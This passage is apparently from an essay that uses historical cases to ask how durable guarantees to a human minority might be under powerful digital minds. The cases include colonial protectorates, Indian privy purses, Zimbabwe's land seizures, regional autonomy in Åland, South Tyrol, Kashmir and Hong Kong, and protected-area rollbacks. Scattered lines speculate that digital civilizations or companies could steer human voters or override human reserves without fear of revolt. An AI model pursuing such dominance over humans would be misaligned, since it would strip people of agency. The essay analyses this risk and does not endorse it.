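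Swaziland's rulers granted so many concessions to settlers and prospectors that the claims covered nearly the whole country, some of it several times over. Britain took charge after the Boer War and in 1907 left the Swazi with only about a third of the land. British protection kept South Africa out but did not restore the land settlers had already taken.

The South Africa Act of 1909, which joined four British colonies into one country, allowed the king to transfer all three territories to the new country if its parliament asked. A schedule to the act listed conditions, including a ban on selling Basutoland's land. The act set no date, and any transfer needed Britain's agreement. British ministers also told Parliament that they would consult the inhabitants beforehand.

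South African prime ministers kept asking for the territories until the 1950s. British governments rarely refused outright, because they wanted South Africa's friendship, but they always found a reason to wait, and their reasons grew stronger over time. After 1931 South Africa's parliament could repeal British laws that applied there, so it could have removed the schedule's conditions soon after a transfer. The territories' inhabitants strongly opposed a transfer, and each new restriction on Black South Africans made it harder for a British minister to overrule that opposition. South Africa left the Commonwealth in 1961, which ended any realistic prospect of a transfer.

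By then South Africa had another motive for wanting the three territories. Adding them to its homelands would have raised the homelands' share of the land from 13% to about 43%, making apartheid look much less unfair, even though most of the added land was Kalahari.

Britain sometimes protected the territories at the expense of their self-government. Seretse Khama, the heir to Bechuanaland's largest chieftaincy, married a white Englishwoman in 1948. South Africa, which was about to ban interracial marriage, objected. A British inquiry found him fit to rule, except that his marriage would cause trouble with neighbouring countries. The British government suppressed the report, exiled him and let him return in 1956 only after he had renounced the chieftaincy. He became Botswana's first president in 1966.

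Botswana and Lesotho (formerly Basutoland) became independent in 1966 and Swaziland in 1968, mostly because Britain was leaving Africa and did not want to keep subsidising them. South Africa accepted this and did not annex any of them. All three depended on it for jobs and trade, so it could put pressure on them without governing them. It later sent soldiers to kill exiled opponents in their capitals, and its blockade of Lesotho in January 1986 helped bring down the government there.

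They were also lucky that South Africa did not want their land for its diamonds. Geologists found the first of Botswana's great diamond deposits in 1967, the year after independence. If they had found it in 1907, Britain's promise to consult the inhabitants would have been much harder to keep, perhaps as hard as the United States' treaty promise to the Lakota over the Black Hills.

### India's princes and their pensions

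Britain had also promised to protect the rulers of about 565 princely states, which covered roughly two-fifths of the Indian subcontinent. When it left in 1947, it announced that its treaties with them would lapse. The princes had given up control of their defence and foreign relations generations earlier, and most had no army capable of resisting the new Indian state.

Nearly all the princely states inside India's borders joined India by independence day, at first handing over control of only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Over the next two years, the Indian government pressed them to merge completely. Hyderabad, the richest, tried to stay independent, and the Indian army took it in September 1948. Rulers who cooperated kept their titles, private property and various privileges. They also received a privy purse, a tax-free annual payment from the government.

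For most states, the purse was 15% of the first 100,000 rupees of annual revenue, 10% of the next 400,000 and 7.5% of the rest, up to a limit of a million rupees. A ruler whose state collected two million rupees therefore got

$$0.15(100{,}000) + 0.10(400{,}000) + 0.075(1{,}500{,}000) = 167{,}500$$

or about 8% of the revenue he had given up. A few of the greatest princes negotiated more than the limit. The smallest purse was 192 rupees a year.

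India's 1950 constitution guaranteed the princes' privy purses and exempted them from parliament's annual vote on spending. But parliament could amend the guarantee without the princes' consent if two-thirds of those voting in each house agreed.

The princes lost the goodwill of the ruling Congress party when many of them went into politics. Several supported opposition parties in the 1967 election, in which Congress did badly, and the party then resolved to abolish the purses. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi argued that hereditary incomes and titles had no place in a democracy with so much poverty. By 1970 the purses cost only 48 million rupees a year, shared among about 280 families, or about 0.09 rupees for each Indian.

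In September 1970 the lower house passed an amendment to end the purses, but the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The government then had the president withdraw recognition from every prince at once, on the theory that this ended their right to the purses. Madhavrao Scindia, whose father had been the last ruler of Gwalior, and other princes challenged the order. In December the Supreme Court ruled that the president's power to recognise rulers did not allow him to abolish them all.

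The ruling gave the princes one more year. Gandhi called an early election and won 352 of the 518 seats. In December 1971 her government passed an amendment that ended both the purses and the titles without compensation, almost 22 years after the constitutional guarantee took effect. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1993.

### The Lancaster House guarantees

Rhodesia's white minority, about 3% of the population, declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. After years of guerrilla war, the two sides agreed on a constitution at Lancaster House in London in December 1979. It gave white voters 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house of parliament. It also restricted land redistribution. The government could force the sale of underused farms, but it had to pay promptly and let owners take the money abroad.

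Whites held 20 of the 100 seats in Zimbabwe's House of Assembly. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the house could abolish these seats, so any white member could block the change. After that, 70 votes were enough, and the other 80 members could outvote them. In 1985 white voters gave 15 of the 20 seats to the party of Ian Smith, who had led white-ruled Rhodesia, which infuriated Prime Minister Robert Mugabe. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, a few months after the seven years ran out.

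The land guarantee had a ten-year term, and the government largely kept to it. Parliament changed the rules in December 1990, eight months after the guarantee expired. Redistribution was still slow. By the late 1990s the state had resettled about 70,000 of the 162,000 families it had planned to resettle, and white farmers still held much of the best land. Their forebears had acquired it under colonial laws that kept Black farmers off it.

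Grenada Chronicle's *Zimbabwe’s land reform enters a new chapter* (2026) describes the land seizures that began after voters rejected a draft constitution in February 2000. The draft would have widened the state's power to take land, and many white farmers had campaigned against it. War veterans and supporters of Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, then began occupying white-owned farms, often violently, and the government made the occupations official. About 4,000 farmers lost roughly 10 million hectares, a quarter of the country. Perhaps 200,000 Black farm workers, whom no clause of the Lancaster House agreement had been written specifically to protect, lost their jobs and usually their homes too.

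In 2005 Zimbabwe amended its constitution to transfer the farms to the state and bar owners from challenging the seizures in court. A group of farmers took their case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, and in 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had discriminated against them by race. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and in 2010 the region's governments suspended the tribunal.

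The seizures are a problem for Guive Assadi's argument that fear of economic damage protects property. Farm output collapsed, foreign governments imposed sanctions, and the new occupants could not borrow against land they did not formally own. Drought and reckless money-printing also contributed to the wider crisis. But Mugabe's party was in danger of losing power, and land was the best reward it had to offer its supporters. A government in that position may accept enormous losses to the country to stay in power.

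### Compensation in bonds

In 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay the former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, dams and other improvements, but nothing for the land itself. It wanted to borrow abroad again, and the unpaid compensation was an obstacle. The first payment was $1 million (Rukuni, 2021, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers*), and the government asked for more time to find the rest.

The terms then got worse. In April 2025 the finance ministry announced a payment of $3.1 million in cash for 378 farms, 1% of what it owed on them, in *Government of Zimbabwe delivers on commitment* (2025). The farmers received most of the balance in government bonds, which pay 2% interest and mature in two to ten years, as Manoko (2025) reports in *Zimbabwe begins payouts to former farm owners*. If an investor requires a yearly return *r*, a bond that pays interest at a rate *c* for *T* years is worth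 this fraction of its face value:

$$\frac{c}{r}\left(1-(1+r)^{-T}\right)+(1+r)^{-T}$$

If investors require a 12% return, a ten-year bond is worth about 43 cents on the dollar. They might well ask for more, since the IMF's *Zimbabwe First Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026) describes the country's external debt as unsustainable. Some farmers rejected the bonds, according to Bloomberg (2026).

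By October 2026 the government had paid $508 million, of which $12.6 million was cash, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). The cash was 0.36% of the agreed sum. A month later the finance minister said the total paid was $800 million in cash and treasury bills.

Foreign owners whose home countries had investment treaties with Zimbabwe have done better, because the treaties let them take the government to international arbitration. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that owners of 93 treaty-protected farms had received $40 million, or 36% of what the government owed them, and were still owed $70.5 million. Zimbabwe is also returning 67 treaty-protected farms that nobody had occupied.

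White farmers have recovered a little of their former position without a treaty. The government will let 409 who never left buy the land they occupy, and will deduct their compensation from the price. About 400 others now farm in joint ventures with Black landholders, who need their experience. The people who received the seized farms also want a guarantee. The lands minister expects the cabinet to approve a policy by the end of 2026 that would make the redistribution irreversible, according to The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe readies new policy that will entrench property rights* (2026). Nothing obvious would stop a later government from reversing that policy too.

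### Bargaining power after the handover

India's princes had almost nothing left to bargain with once they had given up their states. Zimbabwe's white farmers still grew most of the tobacco that earned the country its foreign currency, which helps explain why Mugabe left them alone for so long. In both countries, the group was in most danger when it used its remaining influence against the governing party. A human minority that kept its vote in a mostly digital state could face the same problem. It would need to use the vote to defend its interests, but doing so might turn the majority against it.

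Once the new majorities in India and Zimbabwe had enough votes or the fixed term had expired, they could amend the promises without the consent of the people those promises protected. South Africa could not override the promises to the protectorates alone, because Britain also had to agree. Britain was distant and often neglectful, but it was much stronger than South Africa for most of the period and had little to gain by giving in. The Indian princes also relied on Britain, and they lost its protection in a single summer. People living in a human reserve guaranteed by an outside power would need to consider how long that power intended to stay.

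Losing a guarantee was also much less serious for people who had other resources. The princes remained Indian citizens and kept many of their palaces. Gaj Singh, the former maharaja of Jodhpur, turned part of his palace into a hotel, and Scindia became a cabinet minister. Some minor princes with few assets struggled without their purses. Hans Moravec's plan for humans to live on taxes from robot companies would leave most people as dependent on a guarantee as those minor princes were, unless they also owned property that did not depend on the tax.

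Many white Zimbabweans left before the farm seizures began in 2000. Their number fell from about 230,000 at independence to about 83,000 by 1992. The fixed terms agreed at Lancaster House had given them time to sell their property and move to Britain or South Africa. A ten-year guarantee would be worth much less to humans on Earth if the same neighbour owned every other place they could move to.

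## Why some autonomous regions lasted and others lost their autonomy

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. It belongs to Finland but has had its own parliament since 1922. Finland has nearly 200 times as many people and could end the arrangement by force. Eritrea became self-governing inside Ethiopia in 1952, under a plan approved by the United Nations, and lost its autonomy ten years later.

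India's princes gave up their governments in return for pensions, whereas an autonomous region keeps a government that can object when the state breaks its word. This should make a promise of autonomy harder to break, but states have often broken such promises anyway.

### Åland

Sweden lost Åland to Russia in 1809, along with the rest of Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to rejoin Sweden. According to the Library of Congress (2020), their representatives claimed that 96% of the population agreed. Finland's parliament offered limited home rule in May 1920, but the islanders refused it, and the dispute went to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN.

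In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations ruled that the Åland Islands belonged to Finland, which undertook to protect the islanders' language, culture and customs. The commission advising the Council had warned that it would recommend letting the islanders vote on leaving if Finland refused these guarantees.

Finland promised Åland Swedish-language schools and gave its residents a right to buy back land that outsiders had bought. People who moved there from the mainland had to wait five years before they could vote in local elections. Åland's parliament could also send complaints to the League of Nations.

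Since 1951 the restrictions have been based on the "right of domicile", a kind of regional citizenship. Finnish citizens can apply for it after five years on the islands if they know enough Swedish. They generally need it to own land, run a business or vote for Åland's parliament, and they lose it if they live elsewhere for more than five years. Anyone in Finland can move to Åland without it. A human reserve could use a similar rule to let digital minds work there without letting them buy the land or outvote the residents.

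The Åland Islands lie near Stockholm at the entrance to the Gulf of Bothnia, so Finland might have worried that self-government would let in an enemy. In October 1921, ten countries signed a convention that reduced this danger by banning fortifications and making the islands neutral in wartime. The Soviet Union made a separate agreement with Finland in 1940, and the 1947 peace treaty confirmed the ban, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Centenary celebrations of the autonomy of the Åland Islands set to begin*.

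*The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* (Jansson, 2020), which covers the period up to 1951, shows that Åland's system took decades to work well. In 1939, for example, Finland and Sweden wanted to fortify some of the islands, although many Ålanders objected. The plan stalled because the Soviet Union opposed it.

The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over its role, so Åland has kept its autonomy for 80 years without the guarantor that helped create it. Åland's politicians have asked several times whether the international guarantee could be "unfrozen", and the question has come up in talks on a new autonomy act since 2010, according to Spiliopoulou (2025). Åland's main legal protection now is that its parliament and Finland's must both agree to change or repeal the autonomy act, and Finland's must follow the procedure for amending the constitution.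 The two parliaments have replaced the act twice, in 1951 and 1993.

### South Tyrol

Italy took South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, when about nine in ten South Tyroleans spoke German. Mussolini's government closed their schools, changed their place names and brought in Italian workers. In September 1946 Austria and Italy agreed that Italy would keep the province but give its German speakers self-government, their own schools and fair access to public jobs. The agreement became part of Italy's peace treaty with the Allies.

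The 1946 agreement in which Italy promised Austria that South Tyrol's German speakers would have autonomy did not specify exactly which area would govern itself. Italy's first autonomy statute, in 1948, joined South Tyrol to Trentino, a neighbouring province where nearly everyone spoke Italian, and gave most of the powers to the combined region. In the combined region, Italian speakers outnumbered German speakers by about two to one. Italy could say that it had granted autonomy, although the German speakers could not control the regional government.

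Austria was in a poor position to complain until the Allied occupation ended in 1955. In 1960 it took the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which urged Austria and Italy to negotiate. The following June, South Tyrolean militants blew up dozens of electricity pylons in one night, and bombings over the next few years killed about 20 people.

In 1969 Austria and Italy agreed on 137 measures and a timetable for carrying them out. Austria would declare the dispute over only after the measures were in place. A new statute in 1972 moved most of the region's powers to the province, which now keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes its residents pay. Public jobs go to each language group in proportion to its size. Austria did not declare the dispute over until 1992, so for twenty years Italy had a reason to finish what it had promised. Either country can now take a dispute over the 1946 agreement to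 the International Court of Justice.

South Tyrol's autonomy then shrank, although no one in Rome proposed abolishing it. According to Austria's Federal Chancellery, Italy's Constitutional Court narrowed many of the province's powers on the basis of 2001 constitutional changes to the general division of powers. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni promised in 2022 to restore them. The main German-speaking party later formed a provincial coalition that included her party, which probably helped the effort to restore those powers.

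Italy's Senate approved the reform in May 2026 by 129 votes to none, with 48 abstentions, the local news site Stol.it reported. The reform took effect on 23 June, restoring South Tyrol's lost powers and adding new ones over the environment and trade. Future changes to the statute will need the consent of the province's parliament, a protection Åland already had (Stol.it). Italy also asked for Austria's approval before the final votes (Stol.it).

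André Lecours argues in *Nationalism, Secessionism, and Autonomy* that regions are less likely to want independence if their autonomy keeps adjusting to their circumstances. He contrasts South Tyrol and Flanders with Catalonia and Scotland, where autonomy stayed much the same for long periods. If he is right, a guarantee that nobody could alter might be a poor way to protect a human reserve. Residents would need a way to renegotiate it that their neighbours could not use against them.

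### Eritrea and Kosovo

Eritrea was an Italian colony until Britain captured it in 1941. Ethiopia wanted it, largely for its Red Sea ports. In December 1950 the UN General Assembly decided that Eritrea would be a self-governing unit in a federation with Ethiopia, with its own laws, police and taxes. The UN's commissioner for Eritrea thought the General Assembly could take up the matter again if anyone violated the arrangement.

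The federation of Ethiopia and Eritrea had no government separate from Ethiopia's. Emperor Haile Selassie's officials ran defence, foreign affairs, trade and the ports, and no independent body existed to settle disputes between the two sides. In the 1950s the Ethiopian authorities forced out Eritrean leaders, suppressed political parties and replaced Eritrea's official languages with Amharic. Eritreans petitioned the UN, but it did nothing.

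In November 1962, armed police and soldiers surrounded Eritrea's assembly as its members heard that the federation with Ethiopia was over. Historians disagree about whether the members voted. The United States, which had a valuable communications base in Eritrea and was friendly with Ethiopia's emperor, made no serious objection. Eritreans had begun an armed revolt in 1961, and they won independence in 1993, which left Ethiopia without a coastline.

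Kosovo had a better constitution than Eritrea but lost its autonomy in a similar way. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution gave the mostly Albanian province its own assembly, courts and police, although it remained part of Serbia. Serbia needed the assembly's consent to amend its own constitution on matters affecting Kosovo. Many Serbs resented this veto, and Serbs living in Kosovo complained that Albanian officials discriminated against them.

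Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, got the consent of Kosovo's assembly to reduce the province's autonomy in March 1989, while tanks stood outside and security officials mixed with the members inside. Serbia dissolved the assembly the next year. Its government also took over Kosovo's public companies and ended most teaching in Albanian. Kosovo's Albanians first resisted peacefully under Ibrahim Rugova and set up their own schools. When this had brought no results after several years, a guerrilla army gained support, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to drive Serbian forces out. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, which Serbia still does not accept.

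### Jammu and Kashmir

The Maharaja of Jammu and Kashmir, a princely state with a Muslim majority, joined the state to India in October 1947 while fighters from Pakistan were invading. As in other princely states, India at first took over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's 1950 constitution let the president extend India's powers over the state to other matters if the state's government agreed. The president could end the article only if the state's constituent assembly, which wrote the state's constitution, recommended it.

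That assembly finished its work and dissolved in 1957 without making such a recommendation. Many people concluded that Article 370 was now permanent. Presidential orders could still remove the autonomy it protected, because state governments that depended on Delhi kept agreeing to them. India had already jailed the state's most popular leader, Sheikh Abdullah, in 1953. By the 1990s most of the Indian constitution applied in the state. One of the main protections left was a rule that only permanent residents could own land or hold government jobs.

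The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had long promised to abolish Article 370, arguing that it discouraged investment and gave Kashmiris different rights from other Indians. ACT in New Zealand and Kevin Stitt in Oklahoma made similar appeals to equality. In May 2019 the BJP won a large majority in India's lower house. Jammu and Kashmir had no elected government at the time, so a governor chosen by Delhi ran it and India's parliament acted for its legislature.

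On 5 August 2019 India's president issued an order that replaced the words "constituent assembly" with "legislative assembly" in Article 370. India's parliament, standing in for Kashmir's legislative assembly, then recommended ending the article, so the central government had in effect given itself Kashmir's consent. The government also divided the state into two territories under much closer central control, detained local politicians and cut off telephones and the internet.

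In December 2023, India's Supreme Court upheld the end of Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy. The judges ruled that the government should not have amended Article 370 by redefining a term, but they also held that the article had always been temporary. Ending it required the recommendation of an assembly that no longer existed, which had seemed to make the guarantee permanent. The judges held that, because the assembly was gone, the president could end the article alone.

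### Hong Kong and Tibet

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong was due to expire in 1997. In 1984 Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration, a treaty that promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, its own courts and its existing way of life for fifty years after the handover. China wrote these promises into the Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution. The treaty did not name a court or arbitrator to decide whether China was keeping its promises.

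Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal makes the final decision in ordinary cases, but the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress has the final power to interpret the Basic Law. In 1999 the committee overrode the court's ruling on which children born in mainland China could live in Hong Kong. The court then accepted that the committee may interpret any part of the Basic Law at any time. The full congress can also amend the law. Both bodies answer to the Communist Party, so Beijing can decide its own disputes with Hong Kong.

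The Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason and subversion. In 2003 the government withdrew a bill to do this after about half a million people marched against it. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland led to huge protests, some of which turned violent.

On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It overrides conflicting local laws, lets Hong Kong's leader choose which judges hear security cases and gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret it. In 2021 China cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and required candidates to be vetted for patriotism. In March 2024 the new legislature unanimously passed a second security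 law, which added offences such as treason and external interference.

China says these laws restored order and that security was always the central government's responsibility. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs border and commercial courts. But 23 years into the promised fifty, residents lost the ability to organise an opposition that might win power. Britain called this a breach of the treaty but could not reverse the laws, so it let a large share of Hong Kong's people move to Britain, and well over 100,000 did.

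Hong Kong had also become less important to China. Its economy was about 18% as large as the mainland's in 1997, but only a little over 2% as large by 2020. Hong Kong was still a useful financial centre, so this decline probably doesn't explain the crackdown by itself, but China had far less to lose than in 1997. If a digital economy grew quickly, human contributions to it could become relatively less important within a few years.

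Tibet's promise of autonomy was even weaker. Chinese troops defeated its small army in October 1950, and in May 1951 Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed an agreement that made Tibet part of China. In it, China promised not to change Tibet's political system or the Dalai Lama's position, and not to force reforms. But the agreement did not cover Tibetans in neighbouring provinces, where China began redistributing land in the mid-1950s. Tibetans there revolted, thousands fled to Lhasa, and fighting broke out in the city in March 1959. The Dalai Lama escaped to India, and China abolished his government less than eight years after the agreement.

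### Statistical studies of autonomy

Political scientists have mostly studied whether autonomy prevents war, and only a few have looked at what happens after a state revokes it. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) covers politically active ethnic groups worldwide from 1946 to 2009. It records 136 outbreaks of armed conflict over territory in about 23,500 group-years (one group observed for one year).

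Groups with no autonomy and no share in national government began an armed conflict about once in every 105 group-years. The rate was about once in 220 for groups with autonomy but no share in national government, and about once in 610 for groups with a share. Cederman and colleagues then used a regression to adjust for wealth, population and other differences. Among groups that had never fought the state, autonomy reduced the odds of conflict by about three-quarters. Among groups that had already fought it, autonomy alone had no clear effect, but a share in national government still reduced the odds.

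Losing autonomy had a large effect in the other direction. In this kind of regression, a coefficient *β* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *β*. For groups that had lost their autonomy within the previous two years, the result was

$$e^{1.835} \approx 6.3$$

so their odds of starting a conflict were about six times those of otherwise similar groups. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.7 to 23 times, because few groups had lost autonomy so recently.

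*Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (Siroky and Cuffe, 2015) compared groups that had autonomy, groups that had lost it and groups that had never had it. It covered 324 groups in 100 countries, measured every five years from 1960 to 2000, and counted any sustained separatist movement, including peaceful ones. The odds of such a movement were nearly seven times as high for groups that had lost autonomy as for groups that still had it, and lowest for groups that had never had it. Siroky and Cuffe think this is because losing autonomy gives people a grievance but leaves them with leaders and organisations from the period of self-rule, and because it makes the state's next offer harder to believe.

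Separatism might instead cause states to revoke autonomy. Siroky and Cuffe checked the order of events and used several statistical methods to address this possibility, but accept that they cannot rule it out in every case. They describe Kosovo as relatively peaceful between 1974 and 1990, but in 1981 Albanians there held large protests to demand their own republic within Yugoslavia. Those protests helped persuade many Serbs that the province had too much power.

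*Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (Germann and Sambanis, 2020) found that groups without a separatist movement began a peaceful one in 7.6% of the years soon after a loss of autonomy, compared with 0.8% of other years. Peaceful movements turned violent in 20% of the years soon after a loss and 2% of other years, though the 20% figure is based on only 14 outbreaks of violence.

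Residents of a human reserve would probably care more about how often states withdraw autonomy, and none of these studies gives a rate. The closest is Germann and Sambanis's list of major losses since 1800, which covers more than 750 groups. But the list also counts conquests of independent countries and border changes that cut people off from their home state. According to its appendix, it leaves out partial losses, so it would miss what Italy's Constitutional Court did to South Tyrol. The doctoral dissertation *Politics after Autonomy* (2023) identifies every autonomous region in the world from 1989 to 2019. It finds that armed conflict tends to reduce a region's autonomy, partly because it gives the national government an excuse to centralise, but its summary gives no withdrawal rate either.

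Even a small yearly risk would matter for a reserve meant to last for centuries. If autonomy had a 0.5% chance of being withdrawn each year, it would have a 61% chance of lasting one century and an 8% chance of lasting five centuries.

### Comparing the explanations

The table sets out the conditions that might explain why Åland and South Tyrol still govern themselves.

| Region | Guarantee | Result | Outside party | Whose consent changes needed | Elected national government |
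|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | 1921 | Still in force | League of Nations until 1946, and Sweden | Åland's parliament | Yes |
| South Tyrol | 1946 and 1972 | Still in force after a poor start | Austria | South Tyrol's parliament, but only since 2026 | Yes |
| Eritrea | 1952 | Ended in 1962 | United Nations | In theory, the United Nations | No |
| Kosovo | 1974 | Ended in 1989 | None | Kosovo's assembly | No |
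| Jammu and Kashmir | 1950 | Ended in 2019 | Pakistan, which claimed the territory | An assembly that dissolved in 1957 | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 1984, from 1997 | Much reduced since 2020 | Britain | Nobody in Hong Kong | No |
| Tibet | 1951 | Ended in 1959 | None | No rule | No |

An outside guarantor seems to have mattered most at the beginning. Finland might have promised Åland much less without the League of Nations, and Italy had little reason to replace the 1948 statute covering South Tyrol until Austrian pressure and bombings made the dispute hard to ignore. Austria was too weak to threaten Italy with force, but as a signatory to the 1946 agreement it had a recognised right to complain, which it used for decades. The UN had a similar right in Eritrea but never used it.

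A guarantor can also make things worse if it wants the territory for itself. Sweden accepted the League's ruling on Åland, and Austria asked Italy to govern South Tyrol differently without demanding it back, so both disputes could end without a border change. Pakistan wanted Kashmir and fought several wars with India, so Indian leaders tended to see Kashmiri self-rule as a step towards losing the state.

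A region's veto over changes to its autonomy worked only where the national government could not control the body that had to consent. Kosovo's veto was legally as strong as Åland's, but Kosovo's assembly gave its consent with tanks outside. Finland has never coerced Åland's parliament in this way or let its own parliament vote on Åland's behalf. A human reserve with a similar veto would have to keep its voters and representatives independent, because digital companies could get their consent without force if they could steer people as easily as Moravec expected.

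Independent courts have not reliably protected autonomy. Italy's judges reduced South Tyrol's powers, and India's upheld the end of Kashmir's autonomy. Both courts belonged to the larger state and were interpreting its constitution, so they were not fully neutral. Still, South Tyrol's politicians could respond to unfavourable rulings by negotiating a new law. In Hong Kong, a political body that wanted the changes to the region's autonomy had the final say on how to interpret the law.

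Democracy in the national government best matches which regions kept their autonomy, with India as the exception. Schulte's *Peace through Self-Determination* also links failed autonomy to autocratic rule, nationalist parties and a lack of international attention. Elections can give a small region allies. In Finland, the party of the mainland's Swedish-speaking minority has joined most governments, and in Italy, Meloni's party wanted a share of power in South Tyrol. But India's voters elected a party that had openly promised to end Kashmir's special status. Democracy may therefore protect a region's autonomy mainly when most of the country's voters don't mind it.

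Armies have wanted Åland for centuries, so low strategic value is a poor explanation for its lasting autonomy. The treaties made the islands less useful to all those armies at once. South Tyrol includes the Brenner Pass, one of the main routes across the Alps, but control of the pass mattered much less once Italy and Austria stopped seeing each other as a military threat. Neighbours of a human reserve might similarly agree not to put factories or weapons there, so that each would have less reason to fear that another would take it first.

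Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the favourable conditions tend to occur together. Finland and Italy were democracies with patient neighbours, and neither was at serious risk of being broken up by its autonomous region. Åland is tiny, and South Tyrol has less than 1% of Italy's population.

The statistics suggest that states might also respect autonomy because people who lose it often fight back. Ethiopia lost Eritrea and Serbia lost Kosovo after trying to control them more tightly. China has suffered much less from doing the same in Tibet and Hong Kong because it is so much stronger than either. A digital civilization might have an even larger advantage over humans, and would then have little reason to fear a revolt.

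### Which cases get counted

States often offer autonomy to groups that are already likely to rebel, which makes autonomy look less effective at preventing conflict than it is. Cederman and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing former British colonies, where large groups often kept some self-rule, with former French colonies, which France had governed more centrally. After this correction, autonomy appeared to prevent more conflict. However, whether a country had been a British or French colony only weakly predicted autonomy, so the corrected estimate is not very reliable.

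Some regions may also have kept their autonomy only because the state never wanted much from them. Sudan ended its southern region's autonomy in 1983, after prospectors had found oil there.

Older datasets also overrepresented violent groups. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, searched more widely and found 464 movements for self-rule or independence in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, more than twice as many as earlier datasets listed. Fewer than a third ever became violent, compared with more than half in the older Minorities at Risk dataset, which Siroky and Cuffe used for much of their work. Siroky and Cuffe's estimates may therefore describe violent regions better than peaceful ones.

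People study Åland and South Tyrol because they are models of success, and Kosovo and Kashmir because of their wars, so these well-known examples don't show how long autonomy usually lasts. An estimate would also have to include places like the Faroe Islands, which have governed themselves within Denmark's kingdom since 1948, and Greenland, which has done so since 1979, along with regions that lost their powers so gradually that few outsiders noticed.

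## Nature preserves and isolated peoples: protection the protected cannot enforce

Elephants in a national park have no parliament, lawyers or votes, so unlike Åland or South Tyrol, they can't object to a broken promise. Their protection depends entirely on people outside the park. Humans might be in a similar position if digital minds became so powerful that humans had nothing left to bargain with. Moravec had this possibility in mind when he wondered whether people would end up like animals in a preserve.

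Some human communities already live under protection they can't enforce. They refuse contact with outsiders, so they can't sue or vote, and governments decide for them whether to keep others out.

### How often governments undo protection

Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted three kinds of legal change by which governments weaken or end the protection of natural areas. A downgrade relaxes the limits on what people may do in a protected area, a downsize removes land or sea from it, and a degazettement abolishes it. They searched legal archives in the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, and added existing records from 66 other countries.

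Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries made 3,749 legal changes that weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas, including 346 abolitions. The changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Of the changes whose cause Golden Kroner and colleagues identified, 62% made way for industrial-scale projects such as mines, oil wells, dams, roads and plantations. Another 28% came from local people's need for land or claims to it.

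Laws that changed many parks at once account for 89% of the changes counted. The count therefore exaggerates how often governments chose to weaken a particular park. This pattern also suggests that a human reserve could lose its protection through a general reform that wasn't aimed at it.

Governments later reversed 24% of the changes but made up for only 5% by protecting other areas. Even these replacements often fail to restore what wildlife has lost, according to *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity*, a summary of research at the National University of Singapore.

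The losses are small compared with what governments have added. By 2024, governments protected or conserved 17.6% of the world's land, or nearly 24 million square kilometres, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2024). The area that had lost protection altogether by 2018 equals about 2% of that total. The protected share of the ocean has grown from 7.3% in 2018 to more than 10% in April 2026.

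However, the 2% is probably too low, because most countries' archives are still unsearched. The changes affected 3,048 protected areas, about 1% of the 312,883 listed in Protected Planet's *May 2026 update of the WDPCA and GD-PAME* (2026). But systematic searches found changes to 20% of Australia's protected areas on land and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Colombia, reforms to national laws affected 85%, though many of those changes were later reversed.

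Legal protection helps, but it falls far short of preventing losses. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compared land protected since the 1970s with similar land that was never protected. Across 483 mammal species, local extinctions were half as common on the protected land. But about 13.6% of the world's forest loss between 2001 and 2020 happened inside protected areas, according to a study cited in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*.

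Conservation researchers still rely on the count that ended in 2018. In the University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation*, one of them calls the lack of knowledge about how long protection lasts a "major blind-spot". More recent figures come mostly from campaigners. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, says in *Unprotecting American Lands* (2026) that President Donald Trump has acted in his second term to remove protections from more than 86 million acres (about 348,000 square kilometres). That is two-thirds of the area removed from protection worldwide by 2018, though the two figures aren't equivalent because many of Trump's actions relax rules without abolishing a protected area, and some are unfinished. In August 2026, for example, the government was still only proposing to end a ban on road building and industrial logging across 57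 million acres of national forest, according to Mongabay's *US proposes rescinding Roadless Rule protections for national forests* (2026).

In the tropics, oil and gas blocks overlap with nearly 620,000 square kilometres of protected and conserved areas, and mining concessions with 430,000, according to an October 2026 report described in Mongabay's *COP17* (2026). Governments have left open the possibility of drilling in these blocks, though it may never happen.

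### Why most parks survive

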